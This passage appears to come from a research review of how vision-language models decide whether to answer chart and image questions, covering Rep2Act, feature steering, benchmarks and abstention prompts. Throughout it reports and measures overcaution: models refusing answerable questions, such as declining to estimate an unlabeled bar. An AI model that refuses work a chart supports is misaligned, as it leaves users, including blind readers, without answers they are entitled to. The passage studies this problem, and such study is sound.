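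Their method for closing this gap, Rep2Act, trains the model to write a decision before its reply: A for answerable or U for unanswerable. Two probabilities determine the letter. *P*ₕ comes from a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity, and *P*ᵥ comes from the model's own preference for writing A over U. The system combines them as

*P*(answerable) = *αP*ₕ + (1 − *α*)*P*ᵥ

and chooses A if the result is at least 0.5. For the 3B model, *α* is 0.5, so if *P*ₕ is 0.7 and *P*ᵥ is 0.4, the result is 0.55 and the model answers.

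Training widens the gap between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect letters. It also makes the rest of the reply more likely after the correct letter than after the incorrect one, because the model could otherwise write U and then answer anyway.

The table compares Rep2Act with simpler approaches on the 300 test questions. The false-abstention rate is the percentage of answerable questions that the model did not answer. Wrong answers do not count as abstentions.

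| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | False-abstention rate | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Original, asked the question | 0% | 13.3% |
| Original, asked whether the question can be answered | 18.7% | 68.0% |
| Trained on short replies | 2.0% | 28.0% |
| Trained on short replies with reasoning | 18.7% | 73.3% |
| Trained on detailed replies without separate reasoning | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| Rep2Act | 13.3% | 86.0% |

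Rep2Act reduces unsupported answers but adds unwarranted abstentions. On 900 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, the original model would give about 87 unsupported answers and no unwarranted abstentions, while the Rep2Act version would give 14 unsupported answers and 120 unwarranted abstentions. Rep2Act would make more of these errors in total on that mix, although He and Chen conclude that it does not cause excessive refusal.

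Rep2Act has a lower false-abstention rate than one of the more cautious versions, the model trained on short replies with reasoning, and it also abstains on more of the unanswerable questions. This is evidence that better training can reduce both errors in a model that abstains too often, at least on photographs.

A stronger model may not need the extra training. When He and Chen simply asked Qwen3.8-27B whether each question could be answered, it wrongly rejected 6.7% of the answerable questions and correctly rejected 86.0% of the unanswerable ones. The same prompt worked badly for Claude Haiku 4.5, which rejected 61.6% of the answerable questions.

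Rep2Act transferred only weakly to other tests. The 3B model correctly chose whether to answer on 56.8% of TUBench questions, up from 53.3%, and on 55.4% of questions in UNK-VQA, a test with altered photographs and questions, up from 50.6%. Under TUBench's own prompts, accuracy on pictures of tables rose more, from 55.3% to 71.8%, but the table in every unanswerable question has a blank cell, which could reveal that the question is unanswerable. Given this weak transfer, a chart assistant would probably need training on charts.

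### Steering features

*Dr. No* describes a way to change a model's tendency to abstain without retraining it. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognizable ideas or behaviors.

To find the features linked to abstention, the researchers gave 5,000 answerable questions about photographs and 20,000 unanswerable ones to the open model LLaVA-1.6. They made the unanswerable questions by swapping the picture, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the correct option. They kept only the cases in which the model responded correctly, then compared each feature's average activity when the model abstained with its average when the model answered. At one layer, the strongest abstention feature averaged 19.9 when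 the model abstained and 4.5 when it answered.

The method adds the directions of the top three abstention features to the model's activity and subtracts those of the top three answering features. If *h* is the activity at one position in the prompt, the new activity is

*h*′ = *h* + *gα*(*v*ₐ − *v*꜀),

where *v*ₐ and *v*꜀ are the combined directions for abstaining and answering, and *α* sets the strength. The gate *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the activity of the abstention features. With the published settings, it is about 0.88 at their average activity on the unanswerable examples and 0.12 at their average on the answerable ones. The change is therefore much stronger when the model already shows signs of abstaining.

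The results depended on the test. UNK-VQA contains many kinds of unanswerable question, and each part of MM-UPD contains one.

| Test | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 37.5% → 31.5% | 33.2% → 50.3% |
| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 81.1% → 80.4% | 32.3% → 40.9% |
| MM-UPD, options from another question | 78.8% → 77.9% | 65.3% → 77.4% |
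| MM-UPD, question from another picture | 76.3% → 75.1% | 78.1% → 84.6% |

Steering lowered accuracy on solvable questions by about one percentage point on MM-UPD. On UNK-VQA, it lowered accuracy by six points, and stronger steering lowered it further. These drops could include new wrong answers as well as unwarranted abstentions, so they do not measure the false-abstention rate.

### Can either method make a model abstain less?

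In principle, both methods could be reversed to make a model abstain less. A developer could lower Rep2Act's threshold from 0.5 so that the model answers questions with a lower probability of being answerable. Reversing the sign in *Dr. No* would push the model toward answering, but the researchers mention this only as a possible misuse that could suppress caution, and they do not test it.

*TRAPSBench* did test a reversal, on videos of physical events. The paper used much the same method as He and Chen to find a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B that separated answerable from unanswerable videos. With a prompt that allowed "I don't know", adding the direction raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54%. Subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable videos from 67% to 32%.

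The second result shows that steering can make a model abstain less, but the abstentions it removed were justified. The researchers did not subtract the direction on answerable videos, where the 11% were unwarranted. A method that reduces both kinds of abstention equally is no better than an instruction to guess more often.

Reversing the steering in *Dr. No* would not solve this problem, because its gate opens when the abstention features are active, and they could be just as active during an unwarranted abstention as during a justified one.

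Selective steering would work only if warranted and unwarranted abstentions differ internally in the model. If a model declines to read Lyon's unlabeled bar but its answerability score is as high as for charts it does read, a system could override abstentions when the score is high and leave them alone when it is low. If the model instead represents every unlabeled bar as unanswerable, the score for Lyon would also be low and the override would not help. Researchers could find out which is the case by measuring an over-abstaining model's scores on paired charts.

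### Permission to abstain

Some of the instructions described earlier threatened terrible consequences for mistakes. A plain statement that the model may say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient can work with fewer unwarranted abstentions. *TRAPSBench* reports both rates for 16 models, including these three:

| Model | False-abstention rate, without → with permission | Correct abstention, without → with permission |
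|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.5% → 4.2% | 30% → 83% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.7% → 1.7% | 18% → 64% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.8% → 25.6% | 43% → 76% |

Giving the two large models permission to abstain led to many more justified abstentions and a few more unwarranted ones. For Gemma, a small open model, the increase in unwarranted abstentions was much larger. These rates come from videos rather than charts, but they suggest trying plain permission before adding a stern warning or a verifier agent.

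Wang and Nalisnick (2026) reach a similarly favorable conclusion for ordinary photographs in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* Prompts that permit abstention made models nearly perfectly reliable in several settings. The detailed results in a 2025 version of the work, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, are less reassuring for charts.

In one experiment, models sorted photographs into ten everyday categories and could reply "unknown" if none fitted. In another, they had to classify heart traces (ECGs) as normal or abnormal, and could reply "unknown" if the image did not look like a trace or they could not classify it. The second set contained 1,000 real traces and 500 images of random lines. The published scores imply these false-abstention rates:

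| Model | Photographs | Heart traces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2% | 76% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o-mini recognized all 500 images of random lines but also rejected about 889 of the 1,000 real heart traces. A heart trace is a kind of line chart, so a prompt that works well on photographs may cause many abstentions on charts. Some of these rejections may have been sensible, because a model without medical knowledge may be unable to tell a normal trace from an abnormal one. Qwen2 7B's low rejection rate does not mean it classified the traces correctly. All three models are from 2024 or early 2025.

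For charts, the permission could also state when an estimate counts as an answer. For example, a prompt could tell the model to estimate unlabeled values from the axis, and to abstain only if the visible marks are not enough to answer the question. This would counter the strict standard while still allowing justified abstention.

### Estimating uncertainty from repeated descriptions

Wang and Nalisnick also looked for a sign of uncertainty that needs no access to a model's internal activity. They asked a model to describe the same image 20 times, converted each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

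diversity = 1 − average similarity between pairs of descriptions.

Diversity is close to zero when the descriptions all mean nearly the same thing. It rose as the researchers added noise to ordinary photographs, and it was higher for images that models declined to classify than for those they classified.

The signal failed on pictures of galaxies. As human volunteers disagreed more about a galaxy's type, the models became less accurate, but their descriptions did not become more varied. The models often misclassified ambiguous galaxies while describing them consistently, so low diversity in a model's descriptions does not show that it understands an image.

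For a chart, the description would also have to cover the right detail. Twenty captions could all mention a bar chart of bicycle shops in five cities without showing whether the model can read Lyon's bar. Repeated estimates of that bar would be more informative. If the model declines to answer but its estimates are all between 34 and 36, a system could ask it to reconsider. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, as with the galaxies, so the system should also ask about a city that is not in the chart. Consistent numbers for that city would be a sign that the model is inventing answers.

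### Pairing training questions

Training examples could teach a model that some chart questions can be answered even when a label is missing. One proposal, which the studies above did not test, is to pair every unanswerable chart question in the training data with a closely matched one whose answer must be inferred.

| What is missing from both charts | Answerable twin | Unanswerable twin |
|---|---|---|
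| Labels on the bars | The axis has numbers: about how many shops does Lyon have? | The axis has no numbers: same question |
| The number of people in a 45% slice | The caption gives a total of 200: how many people is that? | No total: same question |
| The figure for 2019 | A note says that sales rose 25% from 2019 to 40 in 2020: what were sales in 2019? | No note: same question |

The correct answers to the first column of twins are about 35, 90 and 32. The twins require inference so that a model can't do well in training by answering only when a number is printed. Some charts without axis numbers should also come with questions about ratios, as in the chart test proposed earlier.

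The strongest support for training on incomplete but answerable examples comes from the optical spectra described earlier. When every incomplete spectrum in the training data was unanswerable, some models learned to abstain whenever data were missing. Including incomplete but answerable examples largely prevented this on tables. The results on plots were less stable, so the effect on charts could be weaker.

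He and Chen's results suggest that balanced labels alone are not enough. All the trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B in the earlier table were trained on both answerable and unanswerable questions, but their false-abstention rates ranged from 2.0% to 18.7%, depending on the kind of reply they were trained to write. A test of paired chart training should therefore vary the training replies as well as the questions.

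### A better reply about Lyon

A good target reply gives an estimate, its range, the way the model read it and what remains unknown. For Lyon's unlabeled bar, it could be:

> There are about 35 shops, probably between 34 and 36. The chart doesn't label the bar with an exact count, but the bar ends halfway between the 30 and 40 marks on the axis.

The answer "There is not enough information" is false and omits an estimate that the chart supports. "Lyon has exactly 35 shops" gives a useful number but is more precise than the axis allows.

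The range helps the reader judge further conclusions. For example, it shows that Lyon may or may not have more shops than a city with a printed value of 35. The explanation also lets a blind reader check the answer by asking another person or model whether the bar ends halfway between 30 and 40.

A range is only useful if it is usually right and reasonably narrow. If "probably" is meant to signal 90% confidence, about 90 of every 100 ranges given with that word should contain the true value. A model could reach 100% by always replying "between 0 and 50", so test results should also include the width of the ranges.

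The same kind of reply works when the chart does not settle the question. If the axis had no numbers and Lyon's bar were twice as tall as the one for Nice, with both bars starting at zero, the model could reply:

> The chart shows that Lyon has about twice as many shops as Nice, but it doesn't show how many Lyon has because the axis has no numbers.
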